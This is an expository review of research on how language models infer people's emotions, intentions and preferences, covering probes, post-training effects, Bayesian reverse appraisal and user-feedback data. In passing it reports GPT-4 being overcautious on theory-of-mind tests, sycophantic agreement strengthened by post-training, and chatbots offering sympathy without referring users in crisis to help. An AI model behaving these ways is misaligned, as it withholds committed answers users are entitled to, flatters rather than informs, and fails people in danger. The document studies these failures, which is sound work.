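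The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It reports closure through advice in all 24 Gemini responses and 23 of GPT-4o's, and closure through hedged wording in 22 of Claude's. At least 69 responses therefore had some form of closure, so at most three could have preserved uncertainty, but the paper counts nine.

Yuan and colleagues collected the responses in March 2025, so newer models may behave differently. They also had no human comparison, and a friend who hears about a cold supervisor will often offer a theory and advice too. The study is good evidence that these models readily offered an interpretation when asked for one, but its 87.5% closure figure is not a reliable rate.

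Research on other kinds of request offers some support. Saparina and Lapata (2025) note in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that models often respond to an ambiguous request by choosing one interpretation without saying so.

### When GPT-4 would not commit

GPT-4 treated people as harder to read than they are in the faux pas stories of *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. In one story, Lisa insults curtains that her friend Jill has only just bought. GPT-4 replied that it was unclear whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, but the test counts only "no" as correct.

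The researchers considered three explanations: GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, might identify several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or might infer the most likely answer but not commit to it. To test these, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly for every story, which suggests the third explanation. The researchers suspect that training meant to stop models from inventing facts had made it too cautious.

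In another set of stories, the remark gave no hint either way. GPT-4 was unsure in 42 of 90 responses to these stories, and people were unsure in 28 of 303. GPT-4's caution seems better justified here than people's confidence, so a departure from human answers is not always an error. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 never expressed uncertainty, even about these stories.

### Why models commit in one setting and hold back in another

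The wording of the question matters, since GPT-4 went from uncertain answers to firm ones on the same stories when the researchers asked what was more likely. "The story doesn't say" is an acceptable reply to a factual question like "Did Lisa know?" But the prompt about the date ended with "What does that tell you?", which calls for an interpretation. Yuan and colleagues had also instructed the models to act as a thoughtful assistant helping someone interpret a situation, so replying that nobody can know would have looked like a refusal to help.

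At least for GPT-4, uncertainty also depended on the evidence in the story. It was unsure in 47% of its responses when the remark gave no hint, but in only 7% when the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know and 19% when it suggested that the speaker did. Yuan and colleagues used only situations they considered unresolvable, so their results can't show whether the models would have been more confident with better evidence.

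The two studies also tested different models about a year and a half apart, and training may have changed how readily models speculate. Asking one current model all three kinds of question (what happened, what is more likely, and what to do) about the same situations would separate the effect of wording from the effect of the model.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Suppose Jill asks a chatbot what Lisa meant, and it replies that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new, so Jill should let it go. The first half would earn credit on the faux pas test because it gives the most likely explanation. The whole reply would count as closure under Yuan and colleagues' criterion.

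## What causes these errors, and what reduces them?

A model that mistakes anger for sadness could have learned to do so at any stage of training. Four causes are plausible. Written text describes feelings more openly than people express them in life. Emotion datasets use outside readers' judgments as the correct labels. People who write about others have biases, which a model may copy. Post-training may also favour kind and conclusive answers. Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by comparing a finished model with its *base model*, the same network before post-training. If the base model already makes an error, post-training didn't create it.

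### Emotions that the text gives away

Writers usually want readers to understand how a character feels, so they name the emotion or choose details that reveal it. People in everyday life often don't name their emotions or make them obvious. A model that learned about emotions from writing about characters should therefore be good at identifying feelings when a text displays them and worse when it doesn't.

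In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, tested whether emotions can be detected from a model's activations when the text has no emotion words. Keeman wrote 96 such scenes. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photo stands near a small urn. Keeman trained linear probes to distinguish eight emotions using the activations of three small models and their base versions, and did the same with 80 texts that name the emotion. The table gives each probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a text with a given emotion above a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

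| Model | Emotion named | Emotion not named | Trained on named, tested on not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, post-trained | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |

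Removing the emotion words lowers the larger models' scores by less than 0.02. The last column shows a stricter test, in which the probe is trained on named emotions and tested on scenes that only imply them. Scores there drop by 0.06 to 0.19, again most for the smallest model. Even that model detected almost perfectly whether a scene was emotional, but it was less accurate at identifying which emotion was present.

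The two sets of texts had different authors, so the missing emotion words may not explain the whole difference. Keeman also decided alone which emotion each scene conveys. More importantly, the scenes still contain deliberate clues to emotion. The urn is there to make the reader think of grief, whereas a widow who asks a chatbot how to cancel a phone contract may give no such clue. The post about a pet dove called Toki was closer to the widow's question, and both readers and models missed what its writer felt. The evidence suggests that larger models don't depend much on emotion words, but it doesn't show how much they depend on writers deliberately including other clues.

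### Labels from outside readers

A model trained on readers' labels of a writer's emotions and intentions learns how readers interpret the text. Its judgments should therefore match readers' labels better than the writer's own, and training it on writers' labels should narrow the gap.

How much of the gap would close is uncertain. Jang and Frassinelli's results with sarcasm suggest that writers' labels are not only scarcer but also harder to learn from the text. Better labels might improve estimates of valence for the monologues that El-Tawil and colleagues studied, but probably not estimates of activation, which human listeners couldn't judge either.

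Labels from outside readers probably affect chatbots less than they affect specialised classifiers, because chatbots learn mostly from ordinary text, in which many people describe their own feelings. Labelled datasets can still influence chatbots through testing. If a developer keeps whichever version agrees best with outside readers, they will also select for those readers' mistakes.

### Biases that models share with people, and biases they don't

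If models copy human biases, they should make the same mistakes as people, and base models should already make them. The error with "thinks" fits well, since people make it too and Olmo 2 made it both before and after post-training. GPT-4o's inferences from choices between sweets also matched human inferences almost perfectly, including the assumption that choosers act deliberately.

Imitation of human readers doesn't explain some other errors. People attributed more malice to the whistleblower than models did, so models can't have learned this more charitable interpretation by copying readers like these. GPT-5.2 also reported too little disgust, an error that outside readers of the same accounts did not make.

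Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, offer weaker evidence against the idea that models simply copy human errors. They asked three small models whether causes within the person or causes in the situation matter more for working out the intent of a social media post. All three gave less weight to the person than the researchers thought the task required, whereas the fundamental attribution error would have led them to give more. However, the question was about the task in general, not about anyone's behaviour.

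### Kind and conclusive answers

People who compare answers during post-training may prefer answers that reach a definite conclusion and interpret everyone's behavior charitably. If so, a post-trained model should draw more definite and more charitable conclusions about people than its base model does.

Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide a good comparison for conclusiveness, although their study concerns ambiguous sentences rather than feelings. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, they had models translate Chinese sentences into English 50 times each. One sentence can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The table shows how often each meaning appeared. The other translations were unusable or meant something else.

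| Model | Base: cat protects / protect the cat | Post-trained: cat protects / protect the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% / 42% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% / 86% | 0% / 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% / 46% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% / 86% | 0% / 100% |

After post-training, every model consistently produced one meaning, but the smaller models produced the opposite meaning from the larger ones. For Qwen3 8B, it was the meaning that its base version had produced less often.

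To measure this across all sentences, the researchers grouped each model's translations by meaning and calculated the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of translations with meaning i. A model that always gives the same meaning scores 0, and one that splits evenly between two meanings scores 0.69 (with natural logarithms). Post-training reduced Qwen2.5 7B's entropy from 1.61 to 0.44 on ambiguous sentences and from 1.31 to 0.38 on unambiguous ones. Most of the variety that disappeared was therefore unrelated to ambiguity, and much of it may have been translation errors. The difference in entropy between the two kinds of sentence, which does reflect ambiguity, fell from 0.30 to 0.06.

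For kindness, the comparison between base and finished models exists but is uninformative. Wu and Shi also ran the base version of Gemma 4 12B, which can't answer a survey reliably, so they first showed it four sample ratings from an unrelated survey. Its ratings still barely differed between texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite (about 0.5 points, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 for the finished model). Its internal reading of intent to harm was no higher than the finished model's. This is some evidence that post-training did not erase an awareness of malice that the base model had, but it doesn't show where the exaggerated duty comes from. Having both versions complete the sentence about why Stephan acted as he did might work better, because base models are good at continuing text.

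Post-training can strengthen a tendency that the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the components of Llama 3.1 8B that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer. The base model already had these components, but post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest, from 0.051 to 0.116. The components that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed. A tendency to read people's motives kindly could also begin in the base model and grow stronger in post-training, but the study looked at agreement with users and did not examine how models judge people.

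None of the studies described here compares base and post-trained models on confused emotions, predictions of risky choices or advice about unclear social situations. The case that post-training causes interpretive closure is therefore based on an analogy with translation. The case that post-training causes kindness is even weaker, although Wu and Dreher found the pattern in all five of their models.

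### Where inside a model an error could arise

A model may give a wrong answer because it failed to detect an emotion, or because it detected the emotion but answered with something else. Looking inside the model can help show which happened, as the probes for motives did with duty and malice. Post-training seems to have little effect on how well models detect emotions. In Keeman's table, the base versions do slightly better without emotion words. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found a small change in the other direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of neurons per layer that can separate emotions rose by an average of 4.8% after post-training. If post-training distorts how models read feelings, it probably does so mainly by changing how they use the emotions they detect.

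Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, traced the process in more detail using 6,800 short descriptions of events. The writers of these descriptions had labelled their own emotion and rated 23 appraisals of the event, such as how pleasant it was and who was responsible. Using probes on ten models, the researchers found that information about the emotion builds up until the middle layers and improves little afterwards. They then copied activations produced by one text into the model's processing of another. When they did this in the middle layers, the model often gave the first text's emotion as its answer for the second.

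Next, they tested whether appraisals influence the answer. For each appraisal they found a direction in the activations of Llama 3.2 1B that predicts the writers' ratings, and removed whatever it shared with the other appraisals. They added the remainder, z, to the activations x:

x′ = x + β z/‖z‖

The number β sets the strength and sign of the change. Strengthening the appraisal that someone else was responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it made "guilt" more common. Strengthening the appraisal of pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride". The change worked in a middle layer but not late in the network, where the emotion seems to be already determined.

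The result suggests how a model might confuse two negative emotions. GPT-4o's mistake about the student insulted in front of their parents, for example, could come from underestimating how much the student blamed the other person. But Tak and colleagues analysed only texts where the model's answer matched the writer's, so their findings explain correct answers rather than errors. Applying the same probes to the texts they left out would show whether the model gets the appraisals wrong before it gets the emotion wrong.

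### How Claude represents the feelings of the person it is talking to

In a conversation, a model has to keep the user's feelings apart from the tone of its own reply. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then averaged its activations for each emotion to get a direction for it. They then wrote eight user messages for which a good reply would have a different emotional tone from the user's. The pattern of emotions at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to the pattern just before Claude's answer (correlation 0.11).

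Claude uses one set of directions to represent the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, almost at right angles to the first, for the other participant. It does not appear to have a separate set for the user, since the researchers found the same two sets when they replaced the user and the assistant with two unnamed people. They also found no lasting record of what each person feels. When a text returns to someone it earlier described as calm, the representation of calm returns too, so the model seems to look up the emotion when it needs it. A probe trained to find a lasting record did well on the researchers' own dialogues, including 76% accuracy on emotions that a character was hiding, but in ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content.

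This makes it risky to treat such activations as a measurement of the user's emotions. In one test, a user reports feeling great because a dose of Tylenol has taken away all the pain. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the direction for "terrified" became more active during the user's message. The increase reflected the danger, which is useful for answering well, but a monitor that treated it as the user's emotion would wrongly report that the user was terrified. Claude's representation of the other speaker's emotion also partly reflects how the current speaker might react to it.

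Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, criticise Sofroniew and colleagues mainly for concluding that Claude has "functional emotions". They argue that a consistent direction for fear in the model's activations looks more like a learned concept than like an emotion. Part of their argument also applies to reading other people. The same event can frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent, depending on how each interprets it. A model needs a stable concept of fear to recognise fear at all, but the concept only indicates what people typically feel in a situation unless the model also works out how this person sees it. Sofroniew and colleagues did not compare their directions with feelings that real users reported. Their comparison of Claude with its base model doesn't help here either, because they measured activations just before the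 reply, where they mostly reflect Claude's planned tone.

### Supplying what the text leaves out

If an error comes from missing information, adding the information should reduce it. Li and colleagues found that telling models who the writer was helped only marginally. Doing so also reduces the writer's privacy and may encourage stereotyping. Giving models a record of each character's mental states raised their scores on novels by several points, though part of that gain may have come from hints about the answers.

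Salemi and colleagues had the model supply the missing information itself. During a wildfire, someone tweeted a link for anyone with horses that needed shelter. Llama 3 8B, prompted to reason step by step, classified the tweet as asking for help. In the new method, the model first generates the user's goal, in this case connecting horse owners with a shelter, and then uses it as a hint when reasoning. With this method, it correctly classified the tweet as offering help. The table shows F1 scores for tweets from two wildfires, as percentages averaged over the two categories.

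| Model and event | Step by step | Told to remove bias | With the user's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Lilac fire | 80.8 | 79.6 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Thomas fire | 82.5 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Lilac fire | 77.6 | 74.0 | 81.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Thomas fire | 79.4 | 79.2 | 87.4 |

Stating the goal improved the scores by 4 to 8 points. Telling the model to remove bias from its answer also gave it a second attempt but did not help, so the gain probably comes from stating the goal and not just from the extra step. On a second task, sorting tweets about floods by topic, the hint was a summary of the tweet, and the same two models gained 1 to 5 points. For tweets in Spanish, Italian and Haitian Creole, the method was the best of the three in 8 of 12 comparisons.

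The method requires at least one more call to the model for every message. It addresses goals that a text leaves unstated, but the model still has to guess them, and if its guess is too charitable, the hint will bias the answer in the same direction. The tests used small, older models, and the labels came from annotators rather than the people who wrote the tweets. It is also easier to establish whether someone is offering shelter than whether they are hurt or annoyed.

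### Training on what writers report

Training on writers' self-reports would address the reliance on outside labels and might also weaken biases copied from readers. It can correct systematic errors, such as when a model consistently underestimates disgust, but it can't remove the noise that arises when two writers use the same words and feel different things, because those words alone don't contain enough information to tell the writers apart.

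None of the studies described here trains a chatbot on writers' own emotions and tests it on new writers. Herbert and colleagues came closest, by further training a model on descriptions of people paired with emotions. They found no significant gender differences afterwards, whereas changing the prompt did not help and adding examples made matters worse. But few of their original tests were significant, so there may have been little bias to remove.

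Researchers can also use self-reports to adjust a model's totals, which costs less than retraining it. Since GPT-5.2 chose disgust about once for every five writers who reported it, a researcher counting disgust in similar texts could multiply the model's total by five. This would correct the total but wouldn't identify the writers the model missed. Both approaches require recruiting people to label their own feelings, which is slow and expensive, and both would reproduce any mistakes in those labels.

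### Asking the person

A chatbot has an option that a reader of old tweets doesn't: it can ask. Suppose its best guess about a user's feelings has probability p of being right, and the user's own answer would be right with probability a. Let c be the cost of asking, as a share of the value of a correct reading. Asking is worthwhile if:

a − p > c

If a model is 60% sure that a user is angry rather than hurt, and users describe their feelings correctly 90% of the time, asking raises the model's chance of being right by 30 percentage points. Asking is worthwhile unless the interruption outweighs that gain. But a model that is wrongly 95% sure will calculate no gain from asking. Overconfidence therefore both produces a wrong reading and prevents the question that would have corrected it.

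In principle, asking the user helps with all four causes, because it replaces an inference with a report. But questions can cause delay and irritation, which may be unacceptable in a crisis. The wording matters too, since "You must be furious" suggests the answer. The experiment with appraisals points to more neutral questions, such as whom the user holds responsible. This question could help separate anger from guilt without naming either, and it would bring in the user's own view of the event, which Goldenberg and Gross consider essential. The studies described here don't measure how much such questions improve a model's readings.

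Asking people what they felt or intended works less well for motives they are reluctant to admit, and for anyone outside the conversation. Nadia can tell a chatbot what she meant by arriving late, but she can only give her own interpretation of what Owen felt, and she has a stake in the answer. The best the chatbot can do is suggest that she ask him.

### Several readings with probabilities

When nobody can ask for more information, a model can still report more than one reading. For the supervisor who had been cold in two meetings, it could list overwork, dissatisfaction and a rumour as possible explanations, with a probability for each. This addresses conclusiveness, whether it comes from post-training or from how a user phrased the question.

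Ordinary accuracy gives a model no reason to answer this way. Suppose that of the people who write "I love morning classes", 60% feel joy and 40% annoyance. A model that always answers "joy" with certainty is right 60% of the time, and so is a model that gives joy a probability of 0.6. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true (1 or 0), does distinguish them:

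- certain of joy: 0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × (1 − 0)² = 0.40
- 60% joy: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

A lower score is better, so the honest probability scores better. Scoring models this way requires labels from the writers themselves, or judgments from many readers if the aim is to predict what readers will infer.

Getting good probabilities out of a model is harder. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers is unreliable, because each post-trained Qwen model gave the same meaning of the cat sentence in every translation, but that meaning differed between models. Asking a model to reason about the alternatives doesn't always work either. Mo and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3 32B listed both meanings of a phrase about damaged machinery, rejected one as less natural and labeled the phrase unambiguous. Asking directly about likelihood may work better,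 as it did when GPT-4 was asked whether Lisa was more likely to have known about the curtains.

A model can list several readings and still give them biased probabilities. If spite is the true explanation in 15% of cases, a model that always gives it a 1% chance will still underestimate it. Listing several readings also gives the user more to read and no simple answer. Some of the readings may do harm if they are wrong. Someone who is told there is a 10% chance that their friend is avoiding them on purpose may remember the possibility but forget that it is unlikely.

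## What goes wrong when preferences are inferred from emotion?

*Preference inference* means estimating what a person wants from evidence such as choices, words or emotional reactions. When a chatbot plans someone's weekend, for example, the user may thank it, complain or go quiet, and each reaction is some evidence of what they want, in addition to their instructions. A model that misreads the reaction will probably misjudge the preference too, but it can also read the reaction correctly and infer the wrong preference from it.

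### From a reaction back to a desire

An event meets or frustrates a desire, the person feels something about it, and some of the feeling shows. An observer who sees the event and the reaction can reason backwards to the desire. Researchers call this *reverse appraisal*, and the review *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* expresses it with Bayes' rule:

P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

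Here o is the outcome, e the person's emotion, and b and d their beliefs and desires. The rule works as it did for John's choice between the box and the basket, but the evidence is an emotion instead of an action.

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested whether people can infer what someone wants and believes from her facial expressions. In their story, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She may want John to live or to die, and she may believe he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned what had happened to John, saw a picture of Grace's face as she found out, and rated the four combinations of belief and desire. They could infer what she wanted but mostly not what she had believed. Another group, who also saw her face before she knew the outcome, could usually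 infer both. For example, if she looked happy while waiting and unhappy afterwards, she had expected a different outcome.

When Grace caused the outcome herself, participants also took her action into account. If the action was unlikely given her beliefs and desires, they failed to infer her beliefs correctly even after seeing both reactions.

A Bayesian model's predictions correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.95 or higher. But Wu and colleagues took the probabilities in the model from other participants, who had rated how plausible each expression would be, so the result shows that people reason consistently from the reactions they expect. It doesn't show that real people react that way, because the researchers had chosen or blended Grace's expressions to fit the story.

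*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models the emotions of players in the game-show finale "Split or Steal". Two players secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model infers from a player's choice how much the player cares about money, fairness and reputation. It then compares the game's outcome with what the player wanted and expected, and predicts 20 emotions, including guilt, envy and relief. A version limited to preferences about money could not reproduce human observers' predictions.

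Reputation matters because a player may split out of generosity or because an audience is watching. Both motives lead to splitting on television, but perhaps to different choices in private. Houlihan and colleagues also say that they modelled how observers think about players and did not check whether the observers were right.

### Three replies of "fine"

A chatbot usually can't see the user's face and may get only a one-word reply. Suppose a user answers a proposed plan with "fine". The true probability of this reply is 0.5 if they dislike the plan but only 0.2 if they like it, because people who like a plan tend to say more. The model takes the word too literally and assumes probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. Before the reply, it assigns even odds that the user dislikes the plan.

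Each "fine" multiplies the odds of dislike by the ratio of the two probabilities. The correct ratio is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and the model's ratio is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. After three independent replies of "fine", the odds of dislike should be 2.5³, or about 15.6 to 1, but the model's odds are 0.75³, or about 0.42 to 1.

| Number of "fine" replies | Correct probability of dislike | Model's probability of dislike |
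|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 71% | 43% |
| 2 | 86% | 36% |
| 3 | 94% | 30% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 5% |

With every reply, the model grows more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the ratio of its assumed probabilities is below 1 when it should be above 1. If it had assumed probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, it would have learned too slowly but in the right direction, reaching 77% confidence in the correct conclusion after three replies.

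Replies other than "fine" don't correct the model's error. It gives such replies a probability of 0.7 if the user dislikes the plan and 0.6 if they like it, so it treats each one as slight evidence of dislike. After 100 independent replies, the model would be almost certain of the wrong preference for both kinds of user. A user who dislikes the plans would say "fine" about 50 times, and the model would put the probability of dislike at about 0.1%. A user who likes them would say "fine" about 20 times, and the model would put it at 99.9%.

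Assuming the replies are independent can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Someone typing on a phone at the end of a long day might answer "fine" three times for the same reason. In the extreme case, the three replies count as one, and the correct probability of dislike is 71%, not 94%. A model that ignores this dependence will be overconfident even if its two probabilities are right.

### People as noisy maximisers

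To infer preferences, a system needs some assumption about how people's behaviour depends on what they want. The most common one in AI research is *Boltzmann rationality*, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise. The probability of a choice c depends on its expected utility, meaning how much the person can expect to value the result:

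P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The number β sets how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose one plan is worth 2 to them and another is worth 1. With β at 0, they choose at random. They pick the better plan 73% of the time with β at 1, and 99% of the time with β at 5. In the experiment on inferring preferences, the formula for choices between sweets sets β to 1. Houlihan and colleagues use the same rule for players' decisions.

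The rule uses one number to cover everything from random to perfect choice, and there is a theoretical case for it as a description of someone for whom working out the best option takes effort. But it treats mistakes as noise, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic. For example, people respond to the framing of an option and misjudge high and low probabilities.

Suppose that 80% of the time, a user accepts whichever of two plans the assistant mentions first, regardless of what the plans are. With β at 1, the rule implies that the first plan is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, more to the user than the second. The true difference might be zero, and more choices with the plans in the same order wouldn't correct the estimate. Switching the order would reveal the mistake. Politeness could cause a similar error that is harder to detect, because a polite user may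 say "fine" to every plan in any order.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that adding known biases to the model of the person may not be enough, because any list may leave out important ones. They prefer models that treat people as making good use of limited time and thought. They also question whether a preference always exists before someone asks about it, since people often construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, a user who says "fine" may not have made up their mind.

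*Human irrationality* (2021) found in experiments that wrongly assuming an agent was Boltzmann-rational, or a noisy maximiser, made inferences about its rewards far less accurate than the irrationality itself did. One simulated agent could see only a few steps ahead, so it went for a nearby reward without noticing one further away. A learner that assumed the agent was a noisy maximiser would conclude that the nearby reward was almost as good as the other, or better. When the learner knew the kind of irrationality, the irrationality sometimes helped it infer the rewards.

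A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback is the worst match for their true preferences among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want. Similarly, a user may say "fine" only because they think a booking can no longer be changed.

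### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Perhaps a system could learn people's preferences and their irrationality together, given enough observations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do so from observations alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behaviour:

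π = p(R)

The planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour π, and many combinations of p and R produce it. Suppose a user accepts every plan an assistant proposes. At least three accounts fit:

- The user wants to accept each plan and acts on that wish.
- The user wants to refuse each plan but always does the opposite of what they want.
- The user has no preference and accepts plans automatically.

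More observations don't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest account doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. All three accounts are about as short as a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account with particular biases is longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the second account, adds almost nothing to the length. This part of the argument is less formal than the rest, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has precisely defined what makes a language reasonable.

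People readily reject the second account because they already have assumptions about how others behave, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. They note that people often agree on who is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. A system needs to get them from somewhere other than the behaviour.

Inferring preferences from emotional reactions still requires assumptions, because a smile or a typed reply is also behaviour and the same argument applies to it. Someone who keeps doing the opposite of what they want should be unhappy, but to recognise that unhappiness, an observer has to assume that people usually smile when they are pleased, or that a terse "fine" is more common among the displeased. These assumptions are sensible, but as the example of the three replies shows, the conclusion can be no more reliable than they are.

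### How a small error becomes a large one

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one distorts the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In the example with "fine", the divergence is about 0.09 for each kind of user.

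The pessimistic result applies when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Even if a person's behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, the inferred preferences could be badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. But the proof constructs such a person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, and real people are unlikely to deviate in this way.

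The optimistic result adds a condition on how behaviour changes with preferences, called strong log-concavity. If θ\* stands for the true preferences and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then:

expected ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Improving the model of the person now lowers the upper limit on the error proportionally. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more strongly on preferences. With an average divergence of 0.05, the limit is 0.05 if c is 2, but 1 if c is 0.1. For terse replies, c is probably closer to 0.1, because people with quite different preferences give them.

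The condition is roughly that once an action becomes less likely as a reward grows, it does not become more likely again as the reward grows further. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give the example that making chocolate even better won't lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Emotional replies may break this rule. A user might say "fine" when content, explain what is wrong with a plan when mildly annoyed, and say "fine" again when furious. The researchers found that small errors in the model of human behavior did only limited damage in grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft, including with data from real players, but they did not test conversations.

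### The same feeling, different wishes

Even a correctly identified emotion can fit several preferences, as with the student annoyed by an early class. Emotions also depend on expectations. In Houlihan and colleagues' model, players judge their winnings against what they expected, so someone who expected $50,000 is disappointed with $10,000 but still wants it. A system could identify the disappointment correctly and still wrongly infer that they didn't want the money.

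The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger explain in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that, in research led by the university, people rated empathetic replies from AI as better than replies from humans. The AI replies also made them feel more heard, cared for and validated. In one study, trained crisis responders wrote the human replies, and the AI still did better most of the time. But when people could choose who would respond to them, they tended to choose a human.

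A system that inferred preferences from how the replies made people feel would give these people AI empathy, while one that inferred them from choices would find them a human. This conflict is an example of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It's unclear whether people want to feel understood, in which case they chose badly, or care who understands them, in which case they chose well. Cameron suggests that people want empathy from someone who knows them and has chosen to be with them. That may be true, but the crisis responders had no such relationship with the participants, so it can't be the whole explanation. The choices also don't show what people would want when no human is available, such as in the middle of the night.

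Knowing how someone feels doesn't guarantee a useful response either. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often did not refer users to help. Voss (2026) identifies the research as Scale AI's DistressBench and says this failure occurred in 35% of test conversations with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although the article's headline, *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, wrongly applies the percentage to chatbots. According to Voss, the problem was worst in longer conversations, where the models offered sympathy instead of a referral.

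A distressed user may want sympathy, and some would find a hotline number dismissive. But someone in danger also needs to know where to get help, whether or not they want to hear it. A model could correctly recognize both the distress and the wish for sympathy and still fail them. The 35% figure comes from test conversations, so it doesn't show how often this happens to real users.

Models also have trouble acting on ordinary preferences that users only imply. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models followed preferences best when users stated them directly, and did worse when a preference showed only in the user's style or in a comment on a past experience. The drop was larger for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini than for the other models, possibly because the others made little use of preferences in any form.

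### What users' reactions in real chats are worth

Developers have millions of conversations in which users react to a model's answers, and several research groups have tried to infer preferences from them. Most users say nothing about an answer's quality. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. *DRIFT* (2025) reports 12% dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction in another dataset, a less lopsided ratio.

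The percentages of users who praise an answer and who complain about it don't show how many were satisfied. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied and 1.25% of them praise the answer, while 85% of the rest complain. Then 1% of all users praise it and 17% complain. But the totals are the same if only 50% are satisfied and 2% of them praise the answer, while 34% of the rest complain. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to find out what the silent users thought.

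A user who stops complaining may still be unhappy. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 complaints to a Chinese AI assistant and found that more than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt to fix the problem. A system that counted complaints would record only that they had stopped. The researchers also note that someone may share an answer because they like it or because they want to complain about it.

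Even open praise doesn't always mean that a model responded well. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised models for answering requests that the models should have refused. GPT-4o mini also detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

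Anger causes the opposite problem, because users may respond angrily when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels, out of roughly 186,000, that had counted such refusals as bad answers. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored the proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with only 28.5% without the corrections. Errors in 0.3% of the labels had taught the model to score refusals too low. The users were angry and did want an answer, so their feelings had not been misread. The mistake was to judge responses by whether they gave users what they wanted.

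### Whether the feedback helps

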